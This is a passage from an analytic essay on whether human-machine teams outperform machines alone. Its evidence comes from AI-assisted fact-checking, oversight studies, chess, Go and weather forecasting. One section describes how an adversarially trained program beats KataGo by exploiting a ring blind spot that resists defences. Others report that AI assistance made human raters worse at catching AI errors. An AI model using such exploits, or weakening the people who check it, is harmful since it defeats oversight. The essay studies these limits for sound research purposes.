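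The published review still compares average performance, but it limits its conclusion to the aspects of performance that the experiments measured, and it accepts augmentation as a sensible goal where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. The referee's point is good, but it assumes that people would catch the rare errors. These experiments could hardly test that, because some used as few as 15 images, and an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases has a 1.5 per cent chance of appearing among 15.

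### Newer experiments with generative AI

Two years later, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their review for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to do nearly all the work of finding papers, reading them and extracting the figures. By late October 2026 the agents had gathered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier review. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61). But only 171 of the comparisons came from experiments that also measured the AI alone. In those, people with AI scored 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52) below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

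That is a somewhat larger loss than the earlier 0.23, as one would expect if machines are pulling ahead, but the difference could easily be chance. On average, generative AI has not yet brought the synergy that Vaccaro hoped for. The combination did better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, an arrangement that only three of the older experiments had tried. This is a correlation across studies, and the ones that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The agents may also have misread some papers. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage and had a second AI model check more, but different models can make the same mistakes.

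Some recent experiments have found gains despite the average loss. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) compared three ways of managing stock. Each started with the output of a conventional mathematical ordering method, which went to a person, to a language model, or to a language model and then a person. The arrangement with both the model and the person had an average score of 0.534 over three scenarios, about 10 per cent higher than the better of the other two, which scored 0.484. Demand and deliveries were the same for every arrangement, so lucky customer orders cannot explain the gain, and a difference this large among participants would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0001).

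This is synergy with the person acting last, an arrangement in which older experiments found losses on average. The person improved the result even after a mathematical method and a language model had been applied. The statistical test allows for differences between participants, but the experiment used only three scenarios, and a different pattern of demand might have favoured the language model alone.

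### Letting the machine choose the cases

A machine that is better than people overall can still be worse on the cases that are hard for it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, applied this idea to amplified oversight, which means using AI to help people supervise AI systems that may outperform them. The task was to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were factually accurate. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, trained a version of Gemini to search the web, select quotations and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the majority verdict. They measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority.

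The machine was right 87.7 per cent of the time, and individual raters were right 75.1 per cent of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the machine's confidence was 62 per cent or lower, it was right 60.5 per cent of the time, while a majority vote of the raters was right 71.3 per cent of the time. Leaving these sentences to the raters and the rest to the machine raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent, or about 30 more sentences judged correctly. The raters had to judge only 15 per cent of the sentences.

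Jain and colleagues then tested nine ways of using the machine's output to help raters. Only showing them the search results and quotations, without the machine's reasoning and verdict, clearly improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences. It raised individual accuracy from 67.3 to 73.3 per cent. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict did better where the machine was right but worse where it was wrong, so they gained little overall. When the machine deferred to raters who saw only the evidence, the two together were 91.3 per cent accurate.

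By a later round, raters from the same pool had more practice and were individually 82.7 per cent accurate without help. The evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing everything, including the machine's confidence, now cut accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1 to 70.0 per cent.

| Who judged the sentences | Earlier rounds | Later round |
|---|---|---|
| Individual raters without help | 75.1% | 82.7% |
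| Machine alone | 87.7% | 87.7% |
| Machine, deferring to raters without help | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Machine, deferring to raters shown the evidence | 91.3% | 90.5% |

Deferring to unassisted raters still beat the machine alone, and by more than before, but assisting the raters no longer helped. Practice may also have contributed to the earlier 91.3 per cent, because that round was open to people who had taken part before. Jain and colleagues call complementarity a moving target, but in their study it changed because the people improved while the machine stayed the same. The transitional view is about machines improving instead. A better machine would probably be unsure about fewer sentences, and the study does not show whether raters would still beat it on those.

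The researchers also picked the 62 per cent threshold using the same sentences on which they then measured the gain, which tends to exaggerate it. A larger follow-up, led by Rishub Jain, avoided this by setting the rules on one set of questions and testing them on another. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 questions, on topics such as factual claims, unsafe plans and deception by AI systems. The researchers deliberately chose tasks that were difficult for models.

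Groups of three raters, deciding by vote, answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet answered 65.3 per cent correctly. On 12.7 per cent of the questions, the raters were right and Sonnet was wrong, so anyone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0 per cent. The practical rules for combining their answers, most of which relied on how confident each side was, fell far short of this. Across 260 set-ups they averaged 0.3 points below the better single source, even when the researchers counted only the best rule in each test. The model's confidence was too poor a guide to whether it was right. When one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet were picked at random, the right one had the higher stated confidence only about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

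Raters who had help from a machine were less useful as a check on it. After seeing three candidate answers from Sonnet, raters were right on 20.6 per cent of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 36.7 per cent without help. Their overall accuracy hardly changed (61.7 per cent with help, 62.5 without). With another method, in which Gemini split the question into parts and filled in most of the answers, overall accuracy rose to 64.5 per cent, but accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. The assistance seems to have raised the correlation between the raters' errors and the machine's, although Shi and colleagues did not design these comparisons to establish cause and effect.

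People who expect a lasting partnership can point to another of their results. Raters' errors correlated less with a model's errors (0.41) than Sonnet's did with Gemini's (0.60). Someone who always knew which answer to believe would score at least 78 per cent by choosing between a model and the raters, but only 74.9 per cent by choosing between the two models. So a second model did not replace the human second opinion, at least for these two models on questions chosen for their difficulty.

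### Merging forecasts afterwards

A formula can also combine the two judgements after each side has finished, so that the person cannot overrule the machine. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, did this with predictions about 30 technology projects on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new products. Over three days in late 2025, everyone predicted which projects would raise the most money. The projects were still collecting funds, so no model could have seen the results in training.

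Each language model compared all 30 projects in pairs, in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons. The same comparisons were split among 346 managers, three each. Three investors with business-school training each ranked all the projects on camera without any technology. The ranking by the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual results. The best investor's ranking reached 0.45, the managers' combined ranking 0.19 and the weakest investor's 0.04. The model put 79 per cent of pairs in the right order and the best investor 67 per cent, though the working paper's introduction puts the investor's figure at only about 60 per cent.

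Csaszar and colleagues combined the best investor's scores with the best model's by putting both on the same scale and adding them with equal weight. The correlation was 0.67, lower than the model's alone but higher than the investor's 0.45. Michigan Ross, the business school where Csaszar works, presents the drop as an "augmentation trap", but no person in the study saw a model's forecast or worked with a model. Compared with the investor alone, the combination is a clear case of augmentation.

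Equal weights are a poor choice when one forecaster is much better than the other, so the drop alone does not prove that the investor had nothing to add. The published figures imply a correlation of about 0.58 between the investor's rankings and the model's. Treating the rankings as ordinary scores gives a rough estimate of the best weight on the investor, about 5 per cent. That weight avoids the loss caused by equal weighting, but the combined forecast still has a correlation of 0.74 with the results, which is no meaningful gain.

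Thirty projects is a small sample, and even the model's lead over the best investor narrowly misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.063). Gemini was also the best of about 20 models, and nobody could have known beforehand that it would be. When the researchers tested the models on 26 further projects, the models' ranking changed a good deal. The managers did much better when judged by how much money their five top-ranked projects raised. Those projects raised 85 per cent as much as the five most successful ones, about the same as for the better models, while the best investor's five raised only 50 per cent as much. This measure depends heavily on a few projects, because one of them raised over a third of all the money.

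Every forecaster worked from the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words. A version of GPT-5, which was also one of the competing models, wrote them from the projects' pages. Using the same summaries gave everyone the same facts but removed any private information. The investors could therefore add to the models' forecasts only by making different mistakes from the same facts, and even the best investors hardly did. Outside the experiment, an investor can telephone the founders or try the prototype before deciding.

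## Chess and Go

People and chess programs, called engines, have the same information about a game, so one would expect chess to be an early case where playing together stops helping. Players have teamed up with engines in public since 1998, and they still disagree about whether it still helps.

### From Deep Blue to freestyle chess

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then world champion, by 3½ to 2½. A year later Kasparov played Veselin Topalov, another top player, in León, Spain, and both could consult a computer during the games. Kasparov called this advanced chess. The match ended 3–3, although he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Ten games are too few to prove much, but the result resembles the case of Meehl's counsellors, where a statistical table helped the poor predictors most. Once both players had a machine to catch their oversights,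 Kasparov's advantage in calculation mattered less.

Freestyle chess let people enter with any mix of players and machines. In June 2005 two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won a freestyle tournament using three computers. They were rated 1685 and 1398, which is club level, while grandmasters are usually rated above 2500. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported that they beat teams of strong grandmasters. Kasparov's claim that a good process can make up for a weak player comes largely from this one tournament.

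The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight freestyle chess tournaments between 2005 and 2008. In the sixth, in June 2007, a machine with 32 processors played without human help and came first among 112 entrants. According to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007), it went on to the final with nine others. Its result is the earliest sign that adding a person might no longer help, but 32 processors was a lot for 2007, and most of the teams it outscored probably had weaker hardware.

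### What the person did

Freestyle chess players often ran several engines, which could recommend different moves. The economist Tyler Cowen recalls in *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (Marginal Revolution, 2024) that when the moves differed, the person usually chose which engine to follow and seldom added his own chess judgement. That would explain how two club players could win.

Wolff Morrow, a former United States champion in correspondence chess, described a slower method to Nastasio (2018) in *Talking modern correspondence chess*. He would play out an engine's suggested plan for some moves, judge the resulting position, then go back and make the engine examine his own ideas and moves that neither he nor the engine had considered. He kept notes sorted by the piece moved, and had used the same computer for ten years. He thought a player could reach a decent rating by copying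 a powerful engine, but not the top.

This method could work because engines can miss good moves that look bad at first. A chess position has far too many continuations for an engine to examine them all, so it soon stops examining moves that look bad and spends its time on the others.

In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023), Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship in correspondence chess, describes a 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian champion. Edwards played a bishop move that seemed to lose a knight, and engines did not recommend it even after days of analysis. But four moves later, White can give up the bishop for a pawn next to the black king and win by force. When Edwards ran an engine from that later position, it evaluated it as winning for White. He had written a book about this type of sacrifice, so he knew where to look. Viswanathan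 Anand, a former world champion, reached the same position soon afterwards and played a different move.

### Regan's measurements

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, tried to measure whether freestyle teams played better than engines alone. He compared the quality of their moves instead of their results, using an approach that Regan and Haworth (2011) developed in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* to rate human players. His first study, in 2010, used the engine Rybka 3 to evaluate the moves. Many of the teams had played with earlier versions of Rybka, which could have biased the comparison. He therefore repeated it in 2013 with a new engine, Stockfish 4, in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*.

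Stockfish searched each position to a depth of 19, roughly 19 moves ahead counting each side's moves separately. For every performance of at least 100 moves, Regan calculated how often the player chose the same move as Stockfish. He also calculated the player's average error, which is how much worse the player's moves were than Stockfish's choices, according to Stockfish's evaluation. He calculated the average both from raw errors and from errors scaled to the position, because people make larger raw errors when one side is already ahead.

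Regan compared 850 freestyle performances with 849 by engines alone, all from 2005 to 2008. If the two groups had been equally good, each would have taken about half of the top places. Ranked by agreement with Stockfish, freestyle teams took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. Ranked by either measure of average error, they took just under half of the top places.

Average error indicates playing strength better than agreement with Stockfish does. A team that compares several engines will tend to choose the move most of them rank first, and Stockfish will often rank it first too, so the teams' high agreement may mainly result from this method. If the top places are typical of the whole field, freestyle teams departed from Stockfish's choice less often than engines did but made larger errors when they did.

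Other features of the study put the teams at a disadvantage, however. Regan traces their worse average error to one group of engine games, from CEGT, an organisation that tests engines against each other. Those engines had two hours for their first 40 moves, whereas the freestyle teams had between 70 and 110 minutes. Stockfish also rarely spent more than 20 seconds checking a move, less time than the players spent on it. Regan argues that a quick check can still show which of two groups makes more mistakes, even if it misses most of them. But it will also count a move like Edwards's bishop move as a mistake, and the best human players claim that they contribute by finding such moves.

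The study shows that freestyle teams were about as good as the best engines of their day, but not whether the people made them better. Cowen, a childhood friend of Regan's, drew a stronger conclusion from the research. According to *How to Catch a Chess Cheater*, a profile of Regan, Cowen's 2013 book *Average Is Over* reported that freestyle teams were stronger than computers alone and predicted an economy of high-performing teams of people and computers. By 2024 Cowen had changed his view of chess, writing in Marginal Revolution that engines had for years been too strong for teaming people with them to make sense. The choice between engines had begun to matter again, because the leading ones now work on quite different principles, but a program was making that choice. If he is right, machines have taken over both the chess and the skill of working with chess engines.

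### Draws in correspondence chess

Correspondence players have days to think about each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use engines, so every strong player is a hybrid of human and engine. The Correspondence Chess League of America lists the results of the first 32 world championship finals, and *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) gives the ICCF's figures for the 33rd.

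| Final | Years | Games | Draws | Games with a winner | Share drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15th | 1996–2002 | 120 | 43 | 77 | 36% |
| 18th | 2003–2005 | 105 | 71 | 34 | 68% |
| 24th | 2009–2012 | 136 | 101 | 35 | 74% |
| 27th | 2011–2014 | 136 | 120 | 16 | 88% |
| 29th | 2015–2018 | 136 | 123 | 13 | 90% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 136 | 127 | 9 | 93% |
| 31st | 2019–2022 | 136 | 121 | 15 | 89% |
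| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 136 | 119 | 17 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 136 | 126 | 10 | 93% |

Chess experts have long believed that a game without mistakes ends in a draw, so the growing share of draws suggests that players make fewer mistakes bad enough to lose. The champions' results show the same trend, with Marjan Šemrl winning 6 of his 16 games in ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final* and Aleksandr Dronov winning 3 of 16 in ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final*.

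The last two rows of the table overstate how often anyone still wins. No game in the 33rd final was decided by the moves played. All ten wins were against Dronov, who died in December 2023 with those games unfinished. The ten players who received those wins drew all their other games and shared the title.

In the 32nd final, Steffen Bock lost 13 of his 16 games, apparently because he stopped playing. Of the other 120 games, four had a winner. *Stockfish vs. Stockfish* (2023), a post on the correspondence player's blog 200 Open Games, reports that two of the four losers made one-move blunders and a third resigned in a level position. That leaves one ordinary win in 120 games, the same count as in The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022).

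### How Edwards won his title

Edwards and three others tied for first in the 32nd final, each with two wins and 14 draws. All four had beaten Bock. Edwards's other win came against Miroslav Michálek, who gave away a knight in what Edwards believes was a clerical error. The tie-break gives more credit for beating opponents who finish higher. Michálek finished half a point above the players Edwards's three rivals had beaten, so Edwards won the title by 68.25 tie-break points to 68.

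He nevertheless denies that he simply had the best computers. He writes that the new ideas and long manoeuvres in his games came from him, and that the computers only checked them. In an interview with Carter (2023), he called computers "miserable planners". He does accept that hardware matters. His two very powerful servers can together evaluate nearly 100 million positions a second, and he reports that Russian players, whom sanctions had cut off from such machines, finished near the bottom of the correspondence Olympiad.

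The game he worked on hardest in the final, against Sergey Osipov, shows what he meant. Edwards chose an opening that would lock the pawns in place, so that he could take a long time to rearrange his pieces without risk. He wanted to force Osipov to push one pawn forward three times, after which White's attack would break through. Forcing the first push took 37 moves. He believed he could force the second too, but only by playing more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have allowed Osipov to claim a draw. Edwards tried another plan, and the game ended in a draw after 119 moves.

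No engine of the time would have looked that far ahead, so the plan was a human contribution, but it did not win the game. The wins he uses to illustrate human ideas come from games that began in 2014, 2016 and 2017, except for one he does not date. A second article, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, is much gloomier. In it he writes that engines using neural networks, which learn to judge positions from huge numbers of examples, have changed everything. Long manoeuvres in locked positions may now be people's main remaining hope.

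### Does a person still add anything?

A titled correspondence player who has analysed with engines for many years argues in *Stockfish vs. Stockfish* that an expert with an engine is hardly stronger than the engine alone. He expects to draw against someone rated 1200 who plays a sound opening and then follows Stockfish. The expert can steer the game, but the opponent's engine will defend any sound position.

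In *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, players disagreed about whether people still add anything to an engine's play. One said that people still matter in the opening, where engines cannot calculate far enough ahead, and cited a recent qualifying game that one side had won as proof that play was not yet perfect. Another looked up the game and found that the loser had played a move that even a weak engine rules out immediately. He thought the person had interfered with the engine and lost because of it. If most of the remaining losses happen this way, people now mainly add errors.

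The championship results cannot show whether human experts add anything to their engines' play, because every player is an expert using an engine. Nearly all the games would be drawn if the experts contributed nothing, but also if each expert prevented the rare mistakes that the engine would have made alone.

Even a match between a hybrid and an engine would need many games to reveal a small advantage. If an expert with an engine won an average of one game in 100 against the same engine playing alone and drew the rest, it would take about 300 games to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one win, but a finalist plays only 16 games in two years or more.

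Nobody seems to have published a trial in which an expert using an engine plays against the same engine running alone, with equal hardware and time per move. Someone in the Lichess discussion proposed entering ICCF events and playing whatever move Stockfish chose after three minutes. He expected every game to be a draw, but knew of nobody willing to make the effort.

The Top Chess Engine Championship reduces draws by starting games from openings that give one side enough of an advantage to win about half the time. The engines play each opening twice, swapping sides, so that the better one can win with the advantage and draw without it. A trial of hybrids could use the same method, but the expert would not get to choose the opening. Morrow considers the opening the most important part of modern correspondence chess, so such a trial might miss most of what a person contributes.

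### When the hybrid era ended

People who use chess as a precedent often say that its hybrid era lasted 15 to 20 years. Counted from Kasparov's match in 1998, that puts the end between 2013 and 2018. (Amodei's version, that the pairing was still ahead fifteen to twenty years ago, implies only that it ended some time after the period from 2006 to 2011.)

The earliest defensible end date is June 2007, when a machine playing alone won the freestyle event, which would make the era nine years long. But that date rests on a single result, and correspondence players were still winning games with their own ideas ten years later. The latest defensible date is October 2022, when the last world final with an ordinary win ended, which would make the era 24 years long. That date is generous, because nobody has shown that the winner won his one game through his own judgement rather than better hardware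 or a longer search.

A range of 15 to 20 years lies between these dates and fits some of the evidence. Edwards beat Lobanov in a 2017 game, and Morrow said in 2018 that hybrids were still ahead but would not be for much longer. The range is a reasonable guess, but no measurement supports it.

The date when people stopped helping chess engines probably also depends on how much time the players have. A freestyle player with two minutes for a move could test one or two ideas, while a correspondence player with five days can test dozens. People quite possibly stopped helping at tournament speed by about 2010 but kept helping in correspondence chess for most of another decade.

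To apply the chess record to other fields, we need to know how long human-machine teams stayed ahead of machines alone after machines overtook unaided people. That overtaking can be dated to Deep Blue's win in 1997 or, as Nastasio does, to about 2005. Depending on the dates chosen, the teams then stayed ahead for anywhere from 2 to 25 years. This range is too wide to provide a timetable for programmers or radiologists.

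### A blind spot in Go programs

Go is an Asian board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and each other's stones. In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, 4–1. Programs have since become much stronger than human players, and KataGo is one of the best.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program purely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97 per cent of its games, even when KataGo ran at settings that make it stronger than any human. The winning program does not play good Go. Its best-known method is to let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surround the ring. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and loses all the stones in the ring at once.

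The trick is simple enough that human experts can learn it and consistently beat superhuman programs without a computer's help. It also works against other leading Go programs without adjustment. Wang and colleagues found that the weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained specifically to resist the attack. In 2024 Tom Tseng, who had worked on the first paper, and colleagues tested three defences, including repeated rounds of such training and a different type of neural network. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring.

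In these games the person played against KataGo, and nobody tested a person as its partner. Still, the results support part of the case for having someone watch for rare failures. KataGo's record in ordinary games did not reveal the problem. The same trick beats several programs, so their errors in these positions must be highly correlated. A second Go program would therefore add little protection, much less than a person who can see that the ring is about to be captured.

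The value of a human supervisor who can overrule KataGo depends on how often opponents use the ring attack. Suppose KataGo plays 1,000 games, one opponent uses the attack, and KataGo would win all the other games. The supervisor can save at most one game. If her changes lose two of the 999 ordinary games, she has done more harm than good, and a person who overruled KataGo whenever she disagreed with it would lose far more than two. If 100 opponents use the attack, KataGo loses about 97 games without her. If she saved all of those, she could lose one in ten of the ordinary games and still do more good than harm.

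Opponents choose whether to use a weakness, so how often it was used in the past is a poor guide to how often it will be used in future. A bank's data feed might fail once a year whatever anyone does, but an applicant who learns how to fool its scoring model can do it again the next day and sell the method to others. The supervisor's job would also have to be narrow, since she would do best to leave ordinary moves alone and step in only when she recognises a known danger, which is a form of deferral.

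But she would first have to know what to look for. An attacking program found this weakness by playing against KataGo, and people learned the trick from its games. Go players had by then been studying superhuman programs for years. A supervisor who only watched KataGo win ordinary games would have had little reason to suspect a problem with rings. Developers who want to find such weaknesses may do better to run another attacking program than to hire another supervisor.

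## Weather forecasting

Weather forecasting has a good record of what a person adds to a machine's choices, which chess lacks. Weather services keep both the computer's forecast and the version a forecaster issued after editing it, and within days can score them against the actual weather. The issued forecast is a hybrid decision in which the person acts last.

### How forecasters edit a computer's forecast

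A numerical weather model starts from an estimate of the present state of the atmosphere and uses the equations of physics to calculate how it will change. Some of its errors repeat, such as predicting temperatures that are too high for a certain valley every night. Since the 1970s the US National Weather Service has corrected such errors with model output statistics (MOS), equations fitted to past model output and the weather that followed. Forecasters call both the model output and the corrected forecasts "guidance".

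In *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (2014), Novak, Bailey and colleagues describe how forecasters at their own national centre used guidance in 2012. For rain, the forecasters relied heavily on fresh observations for the first 6 to 12 hours and almost entirely on their own blends of several models beyond 36 hours. They drew lines of equal rainfall by hand, and software turned them into a grid. For temperature, they weighted each model, then changed the resulting map at any of 448 places where they disagreed with it.

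The centre scores its rain forecasts with the threat score. For a given amount of rain, say an inch (25 mm) in a day, the score is the number of places where at least that much was both forecast and observed, divided by the number where it was forecast, observed or both. Places correctly forecast to get less than an inch do not count, because otherwise a forecaster could score well by never predicting heavy rain.

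Suppose an inch of rain falls at 10 places. The model predicts an inch at 15 places and is right about 5 of them. An inch was forecast, measured or both at 20 places, so the model scores 5/20, or 0.25. The forecaster shifts the rain area slightly, still predicts an inch at 15 places and is right about 6. Her score is 6/19, or about 0.32, which is 26 per cent higher. For temperature, the centre uses the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the error in degrees.

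### Snellman's warning

Leonard Snellman, who headed scientific services in the National Weather Service's Western Region, warned in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (1977) that forecasters were giving up their part in the forecast. A forecaster could now come to work, accept the automated guidance, put it into words and go home without using his knowledge of meteorology, and many did. Snellman called this "meteorological cancer" because it was slowly spreading. Forecasters who departed from the guidance were usually criticized when they were wrong and seldom praised when they were right. He also doubted that people who accepted guidance on ordinary days could take over in a critical situation, and compared them to athletes who have to perform in big games without ever practising.

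His evidence of a decline was thin, as he partly admitted. National surface forecasts had stopped improving after 1969, but he acknowledged that the models might have stopped improving too. In *National Weather Service Public Forecast Verification Summary*, Cooley, Zbar and colleagues found that local forecasters still beat the national guidance between 1973 and 1978, though their margin generally shrank. Better guidance could explain the shrinking margin as easily as lazier forecasters could.

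His remedy has more support. From December 1975 his region scored each office's rain probabilities against those from MOS, ranked the offices by how much they had improved on MOS, and sent out the results every week. The forecasters' lead over MOS had been narrowing, but that winter it widened, and the region issued its best rain forecasts so far. One winter without a comparison group cannot prove that the competition caused the improvement.

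In a separate check covering 16 airports in 1976, forecasters predicted 28 per cent of the occasions when cloud was below 1,000 feet and MOS predicted 11 per cent, yet the official scoring system rated the two as equal. Snellman thought this showed that the system did not measure what mattered to pilots. But a forecaster can catch more low cloud simply by predicting it more often, so these percentages alone do not show which forecasts were better.

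He feared that forecasts would get much worse if people stopped contributing. People kept contributing, and forecasts got much better, mainly because the models improved. Novak and colleagues report that the centre's threat score for day-ahead forecasts of an inch of rain doubled over about 50 years, and that by 2012 a seven-day temperature forecast was as accurate as a three-day one had been in the late 1980s. From 1993 to 2012, the centre's yearly rain scores correlated at about 0.9 with those of the two main American models.

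### Averaging several models

Forecasters who look at several models and settle on a forecast in between are doing by eye roughly what an average does. In the second half of 2003, Baars, Mass and Albright, in *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Versus Model Output Statistics*, compared human forecasts with a plain average of four MOS forecasts, each based on a different model. The forecasts looked up to 48 hours ahead and covered 30 American cities. Each city had its own forecast office, so the forecasters knew the local weather well.

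The forecasters' temperatures were off by 2.35°F on average. This was better than any single MOS forecast (2.56 to 2.68) but slightly worse than the average of the four MOS forecasts (2.29). The forecasters did a little better than that average on the first day's high temperature, with an error of 2.04°F against 2.10°F, and worse on both nights' lows. The average beat them on the probability of rain in every period. It also beat them on days when the temperature changed by at least 10°F from the day before, where one might expect experience to help most.

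The forecasters' bias and that of the averaged MOS rose and fell together over the season, with the forecasters' bias usually a little smaller. The forecasters evidently started from MOS and corrected for some of its known faults. But the similar pattern also suggests that their errors were highly correlated with those of MOS, which would leave them little to add to the average.

That comparison covered four mostly warm months. Mass and Baars (2005), in *The Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts*, extended it to a full year at 29 locations and found that an average of three MOS forecasts matched or beat the forecasters nearly everywhere. Weighting the three by their past errors did better still. A weather office gets new results every day, so it can estimate weights from far more cases than most forecasters have. In other fields, plain averages often beat estimated weights. The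 human forecasters did best relative to MOS on the first day and when temperatures were far from normal for the season.

### The record at the Weather Prediction Center

Novak and colleagues used a longer record to compare the centre's forecasts with several kinds of guidance. The hardest to beat was an automated blend of many models, corrected for typical errors and adjusted to local terrain.

| Forecast | Guidance | How the forecasters did |
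|---|---|---|
| 1 inch of rain, day 1 | Two American models, uncorrected | 20–40% better over two decades |
| 1 inch of rain, day 1 | European model, uncorrected | 5–15% better, 2008–2012 |
| 1 inch of rain, days 1 and 3 | Corrected blend | No significant difference in 2012 |
| 3 inches of rain, day 1 | Corrected blend | About the same |
| 3 inches of rain, day 3 | All competitive guidance | No significant difference, 2011–2012 |
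| High temperature, days 3–7 | MOS | 4–9% better, 2007–2012 |
| High temperature, days 5–7 | European ensemble, corrected | Significantly worse in 2012 |

(An ensemble is a set of runs of the same model from slightly different starting conditions. The corrected European forecast was the average of such a set.)

The top row looks like a stable end state. The threat score of the main American global model, the Global Forecast System (GFS), rose from 0.14 in 1993 to 0.25 in 2012. At that rate, the model would have needed about 13 more years to reach the forecasters' 2012 score. An earlier study put the gap at 14 years in 2001, so the forecasters' lead had barely shrunk despite a decade of progress in the model.

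But the forecasters could see the other models too, and they issued their rain forecast five hours after the GFS output arrived. Some of their advantage over the GFS therefore came from extra information that a program could also have used. The corrected blend used much the same models, came out an hour before the forecasters' deadline and did about as well.

The forecasters' lead over MOS on temperature shrank over 30 years, partly because a better version of MOS came into use in 1998. The lead then recovered to about 5 per cent after forecasters got software for weighting models in 2004 and reliable access to the European model by 2008. Later data cannot explain all of this lead, because a preliminary forecast that they issued four hours before the midday MOS was still 4 to 5 per cent more accurate.

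Forecasters improved MOS temperatures by about 5 per cent on average when they changed them only slightly, and by close to 15 per cent when they changed them by 8°F or more, so they had some skill at recognising large errors. This is the study's best evidence for keeping a person to deal with exceptions, but it shows only that forecasters could improve on MOS. Some of the large changes may just have followed another model whose forecast was already right.

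Novak and colleagues concluded that it was premature to claim that people were better, and asked whether human forecasters' superiority had ended. They noted that they had only two years of data on the corrected guidance, and that wind, cloud and visibility did not yet have equally good corrections.

There appears to be no newer multi-year comparison of everyday human rain and temperature forecasts with the best corrected guidance. But the National Weather Service routinely scores its official forecasts against the National Blend of Models, a corrected combination of many models that it introduced in January 2016. In early checks at weather stations, the Blend was about as accurate as the forecasters.

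### Machine-learned models and hurricanes

Machine-learned weather models do not use the equations of physics. *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), by the hurricane specialist at the Florida television station Local 10, explains how Google DeepMind's model works. The model takes a snapshot of the atmosphere from a conventional European system and predicts what will follow, using patterns learned from weather data back to 1940 and from the tracks of past storms. Once trained, such a model can produce a forecast in minutes on a laptop, whereas a physics-based model takes hours on a supercomputer. Machine-learned models still depend on physics-based ones for their starting snapshots and much of their training data.

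The US National Hurricane Center began using such models in late June 2025. Its specialists consult the models' guidance and, every six hours, forecast each storm's position and wind speed up to five days ahead. The Center compares these forecasts with the models' in *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). In the Atlantic, the specialists' track forecasts were more accurate than the automated blends of models, but DeepMind's were slightly more accurate than the specialists' up to three days ahead. In the eastern Pacific, the specialists set records for accuracy, but DeepMind's forecasts were more accurate than theirs from two to five days ahead.

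Over the 2023 to 2025 seasons, specialists' forecasts of Atlantic storm tracks were about as accurate as the best automated blends, so the specialists were adding little even before the Center included DeepMind's model in those blends in 2026. Specialists did better on wind speed. In the Atlantic in 2025, their wind speed forecasts beat every model at 12 and 96 hours ahead and were about as accurate as DeepMind's at other lead times.

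The specialists also had an advantage in predicting rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots (35 miles per hour) in a day. Over the same three seasons, they caught more of these episodes than the models and had a higher threat score (the Center's "critical success index"). DeepMind's model was available for only part of the last season. Local 10 reports that DeepMind's ensemble was the best of several systems that give probabilities of rapid intensification two to three days ahead, but performed poorly at shorter range. A human advantage at short range would make sense, because specialists can use the latest reports from aircraft flying through the storm. That advantage will last only as long as the models use those reports more slowly or less well.

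The 2026 figures are worse for the specialists. According to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), DeepMind's track errors up to 6 September were as much as 30 per cent smaller than theirs at five days, while the two were about level on wind speed. If typical errors differ by that much, averaging in the specialists' track would help only if the correlation between the two sets of errors were below about 0.7, and both forecasts draw on much of the same information. These figures cover only part of the season and must come largely from Pacific storms, because the year's only Atlantic hurricane struck Florida in October, according to WFTV's *NOAA report shows 2026 hurricane season shattered records*.

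### Why the official forecast can lose to its own guidance

The specialists did not copy DeepMind's track, partly because they also want successive forecasts to agree with each other. A model's track may swing one way and then back six hours later, and officials cannot keep ordering and cancelling an evacuation. Specialists therefore move the official track gradually, knowing that this sacrifices some accuracy. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind had the smallest average track error, but its track shifted back and forth at first. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Hurricane Center who compiled the 2026 figures, judged that the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

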